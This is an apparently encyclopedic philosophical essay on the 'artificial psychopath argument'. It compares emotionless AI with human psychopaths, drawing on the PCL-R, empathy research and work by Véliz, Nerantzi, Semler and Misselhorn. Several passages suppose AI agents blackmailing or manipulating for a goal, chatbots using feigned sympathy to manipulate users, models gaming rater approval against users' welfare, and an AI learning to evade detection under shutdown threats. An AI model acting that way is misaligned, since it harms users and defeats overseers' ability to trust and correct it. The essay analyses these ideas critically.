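# The artificial psychopath argument: would AI without emotion be moral only in words?

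## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, defenders of the artificial psychopath argument compare an AI system that has no feelings with a human psychopath, who can discuss right and wrong as readily as anyone else but seems unmoved by either. They conclude that such a system would be moral only in words. The argument connects an old dispute over whether morality rests on feeling or reason with clinical research on psychopathy.

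Most people know the comparison between AI and psychopaths from headlines. In 2018 journalists called Norman, an image-captioning program that MIT researchers had trained on descriptions of violent deaths, the world's first psychopath AI. A column in La Nación, *ChatGPT*, has since introduced the chatbot to Costa Rican readers as their "nearest psychopath". Norman is an odd example for the argument, because the ordinary captioning program the researchers compared it with had no more feeling than Norman, yet gave harmless descriptions of the same inkblots.

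### The argument, premise by premise

Behind the headlines is an argument that philosophers take seriously. It runs as follows:

1. Moral motivation depends on affect.
2. Psychopaths show what intelligence is like without affect.
3. AI systems have no affect.
4. So AI systems will be fluent in moral talk and unmoved by it.

Affect here covers emotions, moods and bodily feelings of good or bad. Moral motivation means being moved to act by the judgement that an act is right or wrong. The opening premise comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some passion. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies Hume's view to algorithms. The passions that matter most are the moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, which concern other people's interests or one's own wrongdoing.

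If moral motivation depends on affect and AI has no affect, then AI is not motivated by morality. Psychopaths are the evidence for the first premise. Supposedly, they are intelligent but lack moral feeling, and they behave badly, so the missing feeling must explain their conduct. Someone who doubts this reading of psychopaths can still believe that morality depends on feeling, but needs other grounds for it.

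Psychopaths and machines are also less alike than the premises suggest. Psychopaths lack some feelings, but they still get bored and angry, and they want money and status. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, contrasts the two by sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In her account, psychopaths are sentient and lack moral emotions because of some pathology, while a machine lacks them because it feels nothing at all. A machine that feels nothing therefore has no felt appetites to restrain, whereas a psychopath has appetites without the usual restraint.

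### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that psychologists measure together: callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation, and impulsive and antisocial conduct. The modern concept starts with Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941 while working at a state hospital in Georgia. About an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*. They passed mental evaluations easily, conversed pleasantly and saw nothing wrong with themselves, yet their records showed that they had been unable to lead normal lives.

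Cleckley drew up 16 diagnostic criteria from these cases. Some describe apparent good health, such as charm and an absence of nervousness. Others describe a disordered life (irresponsibility, failure to plan) or a lack of real attachment (no remorse, deceptiveness, inability to love). In Noba's teaching text *Psychopathy*, the psychologist Christopher Patrick stresses that Cleckley did not think his patients inherently cruel or violent. Most of the harm they did was not physical and came from impulsive self-centredness. A few had become professors, doctors or businessmen. The cold predator seen in films owes more to writers who studied criminals, such as McCord and McCord, who in 1964 treated "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" as central to the condition.

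Cleckley likened psychopathy to an aphasia of emotion, in which the patient reproduces the sounds and misses the meaning. He called it "semantic dementia", and *The Differentiation of Narrative Styles in Individuals with High Psychopathic Deviate* traces to him the common description of psychopaths' speech as empty of meaning. Johns and Quay wrote in 1962 that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". Mitchell and Blair (2000) quote this phrase in *State of the art*, arguing that the disorder is essentially one of difficulties with emotion, not of crime. Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy whose memoir Nerantzi quotes, wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A computer program that has only processed text about emotions sounds very similar, and I suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from that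 likeness. But the line about words and music is an old slogan, and some researchers trace psychopathy to faults of attention instead.

Researchers now mostly identify psychopaths with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, devised by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, for a total of 0 to 40. The usual cut-off in North America is 30, which about one in five prisoners there reaches. European offenders score lower, and many researchers outside North America use 25. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a German study, included participants who scored 20 or more. The same person may therefore count as a psychopath in one study and not in another. None of these cut-offs seems to mark a natural boundary. According to *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based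 on PCL-R Factor Scores*, earlier research favours treating psychopathy as a difference of degree rather than of kind.

The 20 items fall into two broad groups, or factors. Factor 1 is interpersonal and emotional, and covers superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers an unstable, antisocial way of life, including impulsivity, proneness to boredom, living off others and early behaviour problems. The correlation between the factors is about 0.5, so variation in one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

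Only three items concern a missing feeling: those for remorse or guilt, shallow affect and empathy. Together they account for at most 6 of the 40 points, so a person could reach 30 while scoring zero on all three. That must be rare, since scores on the items tend to rise together. But defenders of the argument need a group of people who differ from everyone else only in feeling, and people who score high on the checklist also differ in self-control and criminal record. When they behave badly, missing emotion is one of several possible causes.

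Nerantzi deals with this by choosing "subclinical" psychopaths, who score very high on Factor 1 and only mildly high on Factor 2. They manipulate others without remorse, but they can plan, hold down a job and often do well in finance. She thinks they are the right comparison because the standard textbook AI agent picks whatever action best achieves its assigned goal, and an impulsive felon doesn't behave like that. The choice makes the analogy neater but weakens the evidence for it. Hare's checklist is a tool for prisons and forensic hospitals. To study adults elsewhere, psychologists have mostly used self-report questionnaires, and one of the best known, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, has a fearlessness factor that is associated with higher well-being and lower anxiety. Findings about prisoners with high scores on both factors may not apply to subclinical psychopaths, and are even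 less likely to apply to software.

### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels or thinks, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. A fraudster who guesses that a widow will be loneliest on the anniversary of her husband's death, and calls her that day, has strong cognitive empathy. Affective empathy would make it hard to go through with the call. In the research that Nerantzi surveys, psychopathic traits are associated with weak affective empathy but not with weak cognitive empathy.

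Language models seem to show the same profile on psychological tests. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models with people on a set of standard tests. The models were strong on cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, which the paper attributes to a lack of genuine emotional experience. However, the measure of affective empathy is a questionnaire on which respondents rate their own emotional reactions. A chatbot's answers will depend heavily on what its developers trained it to write about itself, so the low score is weak evidence about what goes on inside it.

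Some philosophers define empathy in a way that excludes any system without feelings, whatever its test scores. Catrin Misselhorn, in The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, lists three criteria for genuine empathy, and one is that the empathiser feels what the other's emotion is like. This definition leaves open whether a system could be reliably disposed to help people without sharing their feelings.

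### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. They first train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of human writing. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. People constantly write about guilt, fairness and betrayal, so the network has to learn how they talk about these things to predict their writing well. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers helpfully and refuses to help with a crime. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and human raters, another model or an automatic check score them. The training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones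 more frequent. The scores may reward courtesy, a correct proof or working software. The model's fluency in moral talk comes largely from the prediction stage, while the later stages do much to shape how it acts when someone gives it a task.

### Three conclusions

To say that a system is "unmoved" by morality can mean several things, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

The argument's conclusion can be about status, namely that a system without feeling is not a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame. Véliz argues for this with "moral zombies", imaginary beings who behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. They would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but in her view they would still not be moral agents, because whatever cannot feel cannot value anything. Behaviour, good or bad, could therefore neither support nor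 refute the status conclusion. Only a theory of agency can do that, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several accounts on which sentience is not required, including Semler's 2024 argument that AI systems may possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. Véliz fears that if people treat programs as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape responsibility for the harm the programs cause.

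The argument can also be a prediction that the system will do harm. Nerantzi writes that agents who are good at choosing means to their ends but have no moral compass are prone to cause harm. Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, warns that an AI's loving conduct could change "in a single processing cycle" once calculation favoured something else. But a system can lack any motive to do good without having a motive to do harm, as a pocket calculator does. Psychopaths do harm because they want things and little holds them back, so anyone who predicts the same of a machine has to show that training gives it goals that conflict with people's interests, and that nothing else in the training keeps those goals in check.

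Researchers use the term "functional emotion" for an internal state that affects a system's behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything. A functional aversion to cruelty could restrain a machine as effectively as a felt one, so the check need not be a feeling. Feeling does not guarantee good conduct either, since four in five North American prisoners score below the cut-off for psychopathy.

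The argument concludes that a system's moral talk is no evidence of how it will act. People who have trusted a psychopath's apologies will find this persuasive, but to establish it for AI, researchers would have to compare what a model says with what it does in the same sort of situation, over many cases. Even a weak but reliable link between the two would refute the claim.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason for caution other than the psychopath's deceit. It proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, an expression of remorse belongs to the part and does not report a feeling. But an actor who never left the part would keep behaving as the character would, so the character's words would be a fair guide to the actor's later behavior. The status conclusion doesn't help us judge whether words predict behavior, because a moral zombie's promises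 would be exactly as reliable as a person's.

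## The philosophical case that machines without feeling are like psychopaths

Writers who liken machines to psychopaths agree that machines feel nothing but disagree about what feeling does for people. It might guide them when rules don't settle what to do, teach them what harm is, or keep them from using others for their own ends. A machine could have a substitute for one of these functions but not another, so each version of the argument needs its own test.

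### Rules without feeling

The comparison appeared in robot ethics well before chatbots became popular. The argument starts from the claim that people need emotion to notice and respond to what matters morally. On this view, robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, so they have no emotions, and nobody knows what evidence would show that a future robot had them. Engineers can only give robots rules. But moral rules conflict, and a master rule for settling the conflicts will rest on intuitions that people do not all share, even within one culture. A rule to do whatever has the best results requires predictions that are very hard for both computers and people to make. A robot that applied such rules with no feeling for the people they protect would be "psychopathic", and dangerous because it lacked full moral agency.

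This argument tries to show that the robot is not a moral agent and that it will do harm. The prediction of harm depends mostly on the robot's rules being inadequate. In Véliz's example, a programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people frown or cry, but vaccinating a child makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm will still be avoiding frowns and tears, which only stand in for suffering, and it will go wrong again in the next case that nobody foresaw.

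In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that if nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, the problem lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. That seems right, and language models illustrate it. Their developers do not write a moral rule for every case, and the models learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining why a crying child still needs the injection. Part of Véliz's worry remains, because training scores are stand-ins too. A model could learn to win a rater's approval at the expense of a user's welfare.

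Weapons are the hardest case for a machine that only follows rules. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, discusses the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's objection to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A soldier may lawfully shoot a naked enemy soldier, who is still a combatant, but some soldiers find that they cannot because they see him as a fellow human being. A machine would fire without hesitation. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, on the other side, has designed an ethics module that would hold such a weapon to the laws of war. Semler reports that Arkin thinks unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they do not feel fear or frustration.

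Leveringhaus and Arkin could both be right. A soldier without feelings would lack mercy, but also panic and the wish for revenge. The comparison with psychopaths brings out only the lack of mercy, and psychopaths do get angry, so they don't share the advantage of being free from such feelings. Misselhorn adds that mercy is not always a virtue. Someone who could free a hostage only by shooting the captor, and who let the captor go out of compassion, might be doing wrong. She sides with Leveringhaus about war only because she thines nobody has a moral duty to kill in war, so a merciful soldier never fails in a duty. Her objection to the weapons therefore holds even if they obey every law and are unlikely to run amok.

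Someone could accept that robots feel nothing and still want them to join in moral life. People cannot inspect one another's feelings, so they judge a friend's concern by face, voice and conduct, and treat the friend as a moral agent on that basis. If human morality already relies on appearances, a robot that learned to appear emotional might be moral enough for practical purposes, even if it felt nothing.

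The obvious difficulty with judging by appearances is that psychopaths are very good at them. Cleckley's patients charmed the staff who examined them, and only their records revealed their psychopathy. But the records were also appearances, since other people could observe them. People rely on how someone behaves over years, including when there is nothing to gain. A robot would meet that standard if, and only if, its apparent concern extended beyond its words to its conduct.

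In The Conversation, Misselhorn argues that a lonely or ill person has a moral claim to the attention of someone who can really understand suffering. She thinks that giving that person a machine treats them as an object, because it assumes that it makes no difference whether anyone is listening. Her objection is to how people might use the machine, so it would apply even if the machine behaved perfectly.

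### Pain and the understanding of harm

Véliz argues that to act for a moral reason, an agent has to understand why the act matters to the person it affects. To understand what it means to hurt someone, the agent has to know from experience what pain is, which only a sentient being can. Since algorithms are not sentient, she concludes that they cannot act for moral reasons, and that they are neither moral agents nor responsible for the harm they cause.

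Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. The person's aching arms would give a human a reason to help, but Véliz says they only trigger an instruction in the robot, because it has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. She describes human sentience as an internal laboratory in which people try out their actions beforehand. They imagine injuring someone, remember what injury feels like, and flinch. She thinks some acquaintance with pleasure and pain is enough for sympathy, which is why a man can sympathise with a woman in labour.

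Véliz uses psychopaths to answer people who expect morality to arrive with greater intelligence. Psychopaths are as intelligent as anyone else and still do not respond to moral reasons, so intelligence is evidently not enough. They are also sentient, which is consistent with her view because she claims only that moral agency requires sentience, and allows that it may require moral emotions too. She also suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. Both she and Nerantzi cite work by Brislin and colleagues that found a correlation between insensitivity to pain and callousness. If dulled pain made people callous, people who have never felt pain should be the most callous of all.

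Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare condition in which injuries that would be agony for others hardly hurt, if at all. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people with this condition with a control group. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings showed that they knew as much about other people's pain as the controls did. They were also about as likely to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, the patients gave significantly lower and more variable ratings than the controls, and the clips upset them less. Among the patients, but not the controls, how much pain a person saw in others depended strongly on how empathic that person was.

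Taken literally, then, Véliz's premise looks false. A person who has felt almost no pain can still know that burns hurt, recognise someone in pain and care about it. Danziger and colleagues do warn that patients with little empathy may greatly underestimate others' pain when the victim gives no sign of it. This handicap would lead a doctor to give too few painkillers to patients who don't complain, but the doctor would be misjudging the amount of harm and need not be cruel. Machines may well have the same problem. However, the patients judged pain from verbal descriptions as well as anyone else, which is some comfort because language models learn about the world largely through words.

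Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron later scanned the brains of people with the condition. According to *Walking a fine line*, seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex in both patients and controls. Both areas also respond to a person's own pain. The British Psychological Society reports that, among the patients only, those with more empathy showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective when they watched the clips, as if they were working out what they could not simulate. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another possible explanation of the scans, that the insula and cingulate merely register that something important is happening. It also found that dulling people's own pain by hypnosis weakened their brains' response to the pain of others, so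 the two responses seem to be connected in people who do feel pain. Véliz describes how people usually come to understand harm, but the patients appear to do so in a different way.

The patients do have feelings, however. *Pain suffering and the self* points out that images of injured bodies distress them, so they lack the bodily signal but not the capacity to suffer. Véliz could make the weaker claim that an agent needs some kind of feeling to understand harm. No human case could refute that, because there are no people without any feelings to examine. Stewart quotes Véliz's premise with approval and adds that only a central nervous system, which has to be grown and cannot be manufactured, gives access to the meaning of suffering. The patients are harder to reconcile with this view, because they understand a kind of suffering that their own nervous systems largely fail to deliver.

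Véliz draws only a conclusion about status from this. She says that how dangerous an algorithm becomes depends on the goals and limits people program into it.

### The amoral calculator

Nerantzi has made the fullest study of the comparison, and she doesn't take it literally. She thinks psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions but have intact instrumental rationality, the ability to find suitable means to an end. A psychopath knows what is going on, which distinguishes psychopathy from the usual cases of legal insanity. An AI agent also takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it. Both can fake the emotions they lack. A customer-service chatbot can detect that a caller is angry and answer soothingly, although it has never been angry itself.

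Nerantzi connects psychopaths and AI agents through *homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economic theory who always does whatever best serves his own interests. Several scholars have noted that he would count as a subclinical psychopath, and others have compared AI agents to him. Nerantzi argues that for all three, the right thing to do is whatever best achieves the goal. An agent whose only goal is to win at chess will blackmail its opponent if that works, and one whose only goal is profit will manipulate the market.

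Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents "rational calculators of their own interest", but she also says that an AI agent pursues goals that someone else has set, and may be unable to choose or reassess them. An agent that maximises donations to a children's hospital is a calculator in her sense, but not of its own interest. It might still lie to donors, which is a serious worry, but the worry comes from pursuing any single goal without limits, and a kind-hearted fanatic could do the same. Whether training produces agents that pursue goals in this way is a technical question, on which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued for the pessimistic answer.

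There is also a tension between the two traits Nerantzi attributes to machines, a lack of emotion and intact rationality. She accepts that people need emotions to make good decisions of any kind, since emotions direct attention to what is relevant and make some options count for more than others. Psychopaths fit this view well enough, because they have ordinary emotions and lack only the moral ones. But a machine, on her account, has no emotions at all, so it should be hopeless at pursuing goals. If its rationality is nevertheless intact, something else must be directing its attention and weighing its options. If something can replace emotion in those roles, the analogy gives no reason to think that nothing could replace the moral emotions.

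Nerantzi admits that psychopaths and machines lack the moral emotions for different reasons, but replies that both still lack them. That may be enough for her main purpose, which is to ask whether either should bear moral and criminal responsibility, but it is not enough to predict harm, which depends on the machine's goals.

In The Conversation, Misselhorn grants that artificial systems resemble the common picture of psychopaths, since they recognise emotions, imitate empathy and can use the imitation to manipulate people. But psychopaths choose their own purposes, while designers choose the machine's. Designers build "empathetic" systems to keep drivers calm and students motivated, or to win customers and votes. A company that uses simulated sympathy to sell subscriptions applies the psychopath's method to ordinary commercial ends. Her version of the argument supports the conclusion that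 such machines would be moral only in words, because a listener cannot tell from a machine's sympathetic tone what the machine is for.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano attributes machine sociopathy to a lack of consciousness. In a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Futurism, he warned that a sociopathic machine with the power to make consequential decisions would be very dangerous, and that the crisis might be one to five years away. He proposed a reverse Turing test, in which a computer has to tell whether it is talking to a human or to another computer, to show whether it understands how conscious minds interact. This is a poor test for sociopathy, because human sociopaths are conscious, many of them read other people well, and they would presumably pass it.

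### Giving the machine something to lose

Other researchers have used the comparison to guide AI design. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes the neurologist Antonio Damasio, argue that engineers have so far given machines only cognitive empathy and a display of sympathy. They think leaving out affect encourages sociopathic behaviour, and conclude that AI has to be vulnerable and fully empathic to be safe. Crable explains the reasoning in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* Human sociopaths also learn how to react to other people's emotions, but this hardly stops them from doing harm, and unlike machines, they at least fear for themselves.

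The remedy is to program the machine to treat certain internal variables as its "health" and keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it, so that the machine behaves, in Damasio's words, "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, supports this approach for a practical reason. A model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated, so a list of prohibitions will never be complete.

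Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested the idea in simulation. Man is also one of the group. They modelled their first experiment on studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents each have a high or low energy level, and at every step a high level has a one in ten chance of dropping. Only one agent has food, and it can either eat or pass food to its partner. If either agent runs low for too long, the episode ends. The agent with the food learns by reinforcement and is rewarded for reducing its "drive", which measures how far its energy is from the ideal level.

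Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent. The first knew and cared only about its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. The third could not see that level, but half of its partner's drive was added to its own, so its partner's hunger acted partly as its own. They call this affective empathy. The fourth had both. The first two rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. The third kept both agents going by passing food constantly, and the fourth learned to pass it mainly when its partner needed it. The result held in worlds where the agents could move around. In one run, an agent fetched food for a partner that had become too weak to move.

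This shows that seeing a need and acting on it are different things, but it is much weaker evidence that machines need feelings. The agent that could see its partner's hunger ignored it because its reward did not depend on the partner's welfare, and Yoshida and Man had worked out in advance that an agent rewarded only for its own energy would not share. What they call affective empathy is an extra term in a sum, multiplied by 0.5. These agents are examples of functional emotion, and there is no need to suppose that they feel anything. They suggest that a machine can come to help others if its goal includes their welfare.

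The experiment also suggests that vulnerability alone is not a remedy. All four agents had needs of their own, and the two with only those needs let the partner starve. An agent with appetites and no concern for anyone else is closer to a psychopath than one with no appetites at all. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown for acting immorally might only teach it to avoid detection. A machine built to protect its own "health" would have the same incentive, unless its concern for others was at least as strong. If the group is right about the danger, coupling the machine's goals to other people's welfare is the important part of the proposal, and giving the machine something to lose could make matters worse.

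### Moral reasons without consciousness

Semler disputes the premise that these writers share. Semler argues that if philosophers helped engineers build a robot, and could give it any ability except consciousness, they could still make it a moral agent. The argument goes through the abilities that moral agency seems to require.

The robot would have to act, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. None of these has to feel like anything. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take a passport to Zurich, without any experience of believing it. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard in the same way. The robot would also need moral concepts such as pain. It could not know what pain feels like, but it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know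 its obligations.

The machine would also have to respond to moral reasons. Suppose the quickest way home would injure a bystander. A responsive agent notices the bystander, counts the injury as a reason against that route, and would choose differently if the facts were different. Finally, the machine would need to understand why an act is wrong, which for Semler means being able to follow and give explanations and apply them to new cases. People already do this for suffering they cannot imagine. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet many people understand why hurting one is wrong.

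Semler and Véliz disagree largely about desire. According to Semler, a robot that believes helping is right and wants to do what is right acts for a moral reason when it carries someone's groceries. Véliz would say that the robot has instructions but no wants. Semler relies on a common view that a desire is any state that combines with beliefs to produce action, while Véliz thinks an agent has to feel moved by a reason. No discovery about how the robot works would settle which of them is right. Semler does raise a good question about why experience of pain should be indispensable. If a little of it, such as a burnt finger, is enough for understanding things as different as depression or exile, then most of the understanding must come from somewhere else, and it is unclear why the pain is needed at all.

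Semler admits that the positive case is partly speculative, because the people in the examples are all conscious and nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. The example of people born without pain supports the argument more strongly than the octopus example, because these people have almost no experience of the pain they have to understand. But they still have other feelings, so their case doesn't show that moral understanding is possible without any feeling.

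Semler also questions whether psychopaths are evidence for the original argument. They may be moral agents who understand morality and choose to ignore it. Or they may fail as moral agents because they govern themselves badly, not because they do not share other people's feelings. On either reading, psychopaths are weak evidence about a machine that reasons well and feels nothing.

Misselhorn takes a middle position. She starts with Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. She thinks a machine can do better if it recognises which features of a situation are morally relevant and responds to them as such, as when a chatbot notices that a user is in a mental crisis and offers help. She calls such a system a moral agent in a functional sense, without compassion, guilt or responsibility. Its status also depends on people, so if humanity died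 out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, though the last surviving human still would be. The shopkeeper resembles the subclinical psychopath more than the chatbot does, because he is honest only as long as it is profitable.

Accepting machines as moral agents would not mean letting them decide everything. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that people should sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker even to a genuine artificial moral agent that reasons just as well. Some decisions belong to relationships, and others call for a responsibility that an agent without feelings or welfare of its own cannot take on. These reasons for keeping certain jobs for people do not depend on any fear that machines would be like psychopaths.

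Motivation is the weakest part of Semler's case. Semler argues that people sometimes do what is right because it is right, and not for pleasure, so moral motivation cannot depend on feeling. This does not follow, because someone who helps a stranger purely for the stranger's sake may still be moved by felt concern. Hume's followers can deny that all human motives are selfish and still hold that passions move people to act. Semler argues more convincingly that a being that feels nothing gets no enjoyment from satisfying its own wants, so it has no special reason to put itself first and might well have more desires about others than about itself.

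The machine would still have to get those desires from somewhere, and Semler concedes that some other factor would have to motivate it. Philosophers known as motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act wrong already brings some motivation with it. If they are right, a machine that really made such judgements would be moved by them to some degree. Otherwise, its makers would have to supply the motive separately, as Yoshida and Man did when they added the partner's hunger to the agent's own.

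## Whether moral judgement requires emotion

The standard objection to motivational internalism is the amoralist, an imaginary person who sincerely judges an act to be wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. If such a person is possible, sincere moral judgement can occur without motivation, and internalism is false. Philosophers debated this thought experiment long before they took an interest in clinical research. Psychopaths then seemed to be real examples, and since the late 1990s philosophers have used them to test whether morality rests on emotion or on reason.

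People might need emotion to make moral judgements at all, or they might need it only to act on those judgements. A machine without feelings would not understand its own moral talk in the first case, and would understand it but not care in the second.

### The amoralist

Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, describes two views of moral motivation. Externalists, who mostly follow Hume, think that a person can recognise a moral requirement without caring about it. On their view, a further desire motivates people, such as a general wish to do the right thing or a wish to help their own child. Externalists can easily explain psychopaths as people who recognise moral requirements but lack the further desire. Internalists deny that someone can recognise a moral requirement without caring about it at all, so they need a different account of psychopaths.

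Internalists accept that people sometimes fail to do what they think right. Someone who has promised to visit a friend in hospital may feel the pull of the promise and watch television instead. Only complete indifference would refute internalism, and that is hard to establish from the outside. An offender with a long criminal record may still have felt some pull that was too weak to stop him.

The usual internalist reply is that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements. On this view, they use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, much as an atheist can say that eating meat on Good Friday is a sin. Michael Smith defended this reply in 1994 with a comparison to colour. Suppose that someone blind from birth could reliably name the colours of things. Philosophers could still disagree about whether she had mastered colour words, since she would never have seen a colour. Smith thinks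 they could also disagree about whether an amoralist who uses moral words correctly has mastered them.

Denham develops a similar idea from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Imagine a man whose brain injury prevents him from seeing what pictures show. Using a long rule book that lists which arrangements of lines and colours on a grid depict a tree or a bowl of fruit, he could correctly identify simple pictures, but he would be calculating the answer. Murdoch thought that people learn what morality requires by attending to others with compassion, and that anyone who sees a situation accurately in this way already feels drawn to respond. Denham argues that psychopaths fit this account, because their trouble with moral understanding and their lack of motivation seem to go together.

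If internalists use the inverted-commas reply to deny that anyone who is unmoved is making a moral judgement, psychopaths cannot be evidence for or against their view. To use psychopaths as evidence, they need some sign that the judgement is missing other than the missing motivation. Psychologists have looked for one by testing whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions, with conflicting results.

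Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned the rules of a foreign community and can apply them perfectly without thinking that they bind her. Someone can know how other people use "wrong" without believing that an act is wrong, and nobody can know that an act is wrong without believing it. Levy therefore predicts that psychopaths who have nothing to gain from making a good impression will deny that some moral rules apply to them. Researchers could test this prediction, which doesn't rely on any theory of motivation.

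Some philosophers reject the choice between real moral judgements and sham ones. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, cites Victor Kumar's view that psychopaths make "proto moral judgments", which would make them poor counterexamples to internalism because they only get part of the way to a judgement. Sackris doubts that psychopaths have lost anything distinctively moral. He argues that people use one general capacity for judgement on moral and other questions, so nobody could lose the moral part and keep the rest. This is a good argument against the idea that psychopaths have a broken moral organ in the brain. It is less effective against Smith or Denham, because a colour-blind person also has an intact capacity for judgement and lacks only some of the material it works on.

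### Whether psychopaths reason normally

Much of the dispute about psychopaths is between sentimentalists and rationalists. Sentimentalists ground normal moral judgement in emotion, while rationalists think moral understanding and motivation depend essentially on the capacity to reason (Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan, 2018).

The best-known argument from psychopaths against rationalism is in Shaun Nichols's *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). If moral judgement came from reason alone, anyone who reasoned normally would make normal moral judgements. Psychopaths seem to reason normally, since they have ordinary intelligence and can work out what other people believe and want. Yet they seem not to grasp moral wrongs as other people do. The obvious remaining difference is that others' distress affects them much less. Nichols concludes that ordinary moral judgement has an emotional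 component. In his account, it combines knowledge of rules with an emotional response to suffering, which gives the rules against harm their special weight.

Nichols also questioned whether motivation is part of the idea of a moral judgement. He told students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most answered that the man really did understand that it was wrong. Ordinary speakers apparently don't find the idea of an amoralist contradictory. Smith could reply that on his theory a moral judgement has to motivate people only insofar as they are rational, and students' opinions cannot establish whether the criminal is rational.

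The philosopher Chris Zarpentine thinks that rational amoralists, if they exist, create a worse problem. Some rationalists hold that a moral requirement is, by definition, something that every rational person has reason to follow. If some perfectly rational people have no such reason, nothing fits the definition and there are no moral requirements. Zarpentine would reject rationalism rather than accept that conclusion.

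Even if Nichols is right, his conclusion is about how human beings come to make moral judgements. The artificial psychopath argument requires the stronger claim that every possible mind would need emotion to make them. The human case does not show this, any more than the importance of wings to birds shows that nothing else can fly.

Heidi Maibom replied to Nichols in 2005 that psychopaths may do well on intelligence tests but reason poorly about what to do. Robert Hare tells of a psychopath who forgot his wallet on the way to a party and bludgeoned a shopkeeper to avoid paying for beer. Another, whom Levy mentions, told interviewers in prison that he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these careers. Maibom argues that a person who fixes on a goal and cannot keep much else in mind will overlook the rules and other people's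 welfare. He could hardly apply Kant's test of whether he could will that everyone act on the same principle. On this account, immorality could be a failure of reason.

Poor practical reasoning doesn't explain why psychopaths feel no remorse, because bad planning is more common than callousness and plenty of impulsive people are horrified afterwards by what they have done. Some psychopaths may also plan very well. Jurjako and colleagues mention research suggesting that psychopaths who stay out of prison have better than average rational capacities and self-control.

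*On Rational Amoralists* argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, the word does not fit every psychopath. If it means failing to treat other people's interests as reasons, rationalists have assumed what Nichols disputes. Maibom's reply works better as a warning about the evidence than as a defence of rationalism, because it adds poor practical reasoning to the possible causes of psychopaths' conduct.

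Another defence of rationalism is that it is compatible with the evidence critics cite against it, as Kennett (2006) concludes in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, explains how it could be. He accepts that psychopaths behave immorally mainly because of deficits in affect, but draws on Damasio's work to argue that affect is part of how people respond to rational norms. If so, moral rules could be rules of reason that people cannot follow without affect.

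If Coates is right, an AI that reasons well but lacks affect could fail to respond to moral reasons, even if rationalism is true and morality rests on reason. The exception would be an AI in which something else served the same function as affect. Patients with frontal lobe injuries provide a more direct test of this idea, and of internalism, than psychopaths do.

### Autism and the man of cold temperament

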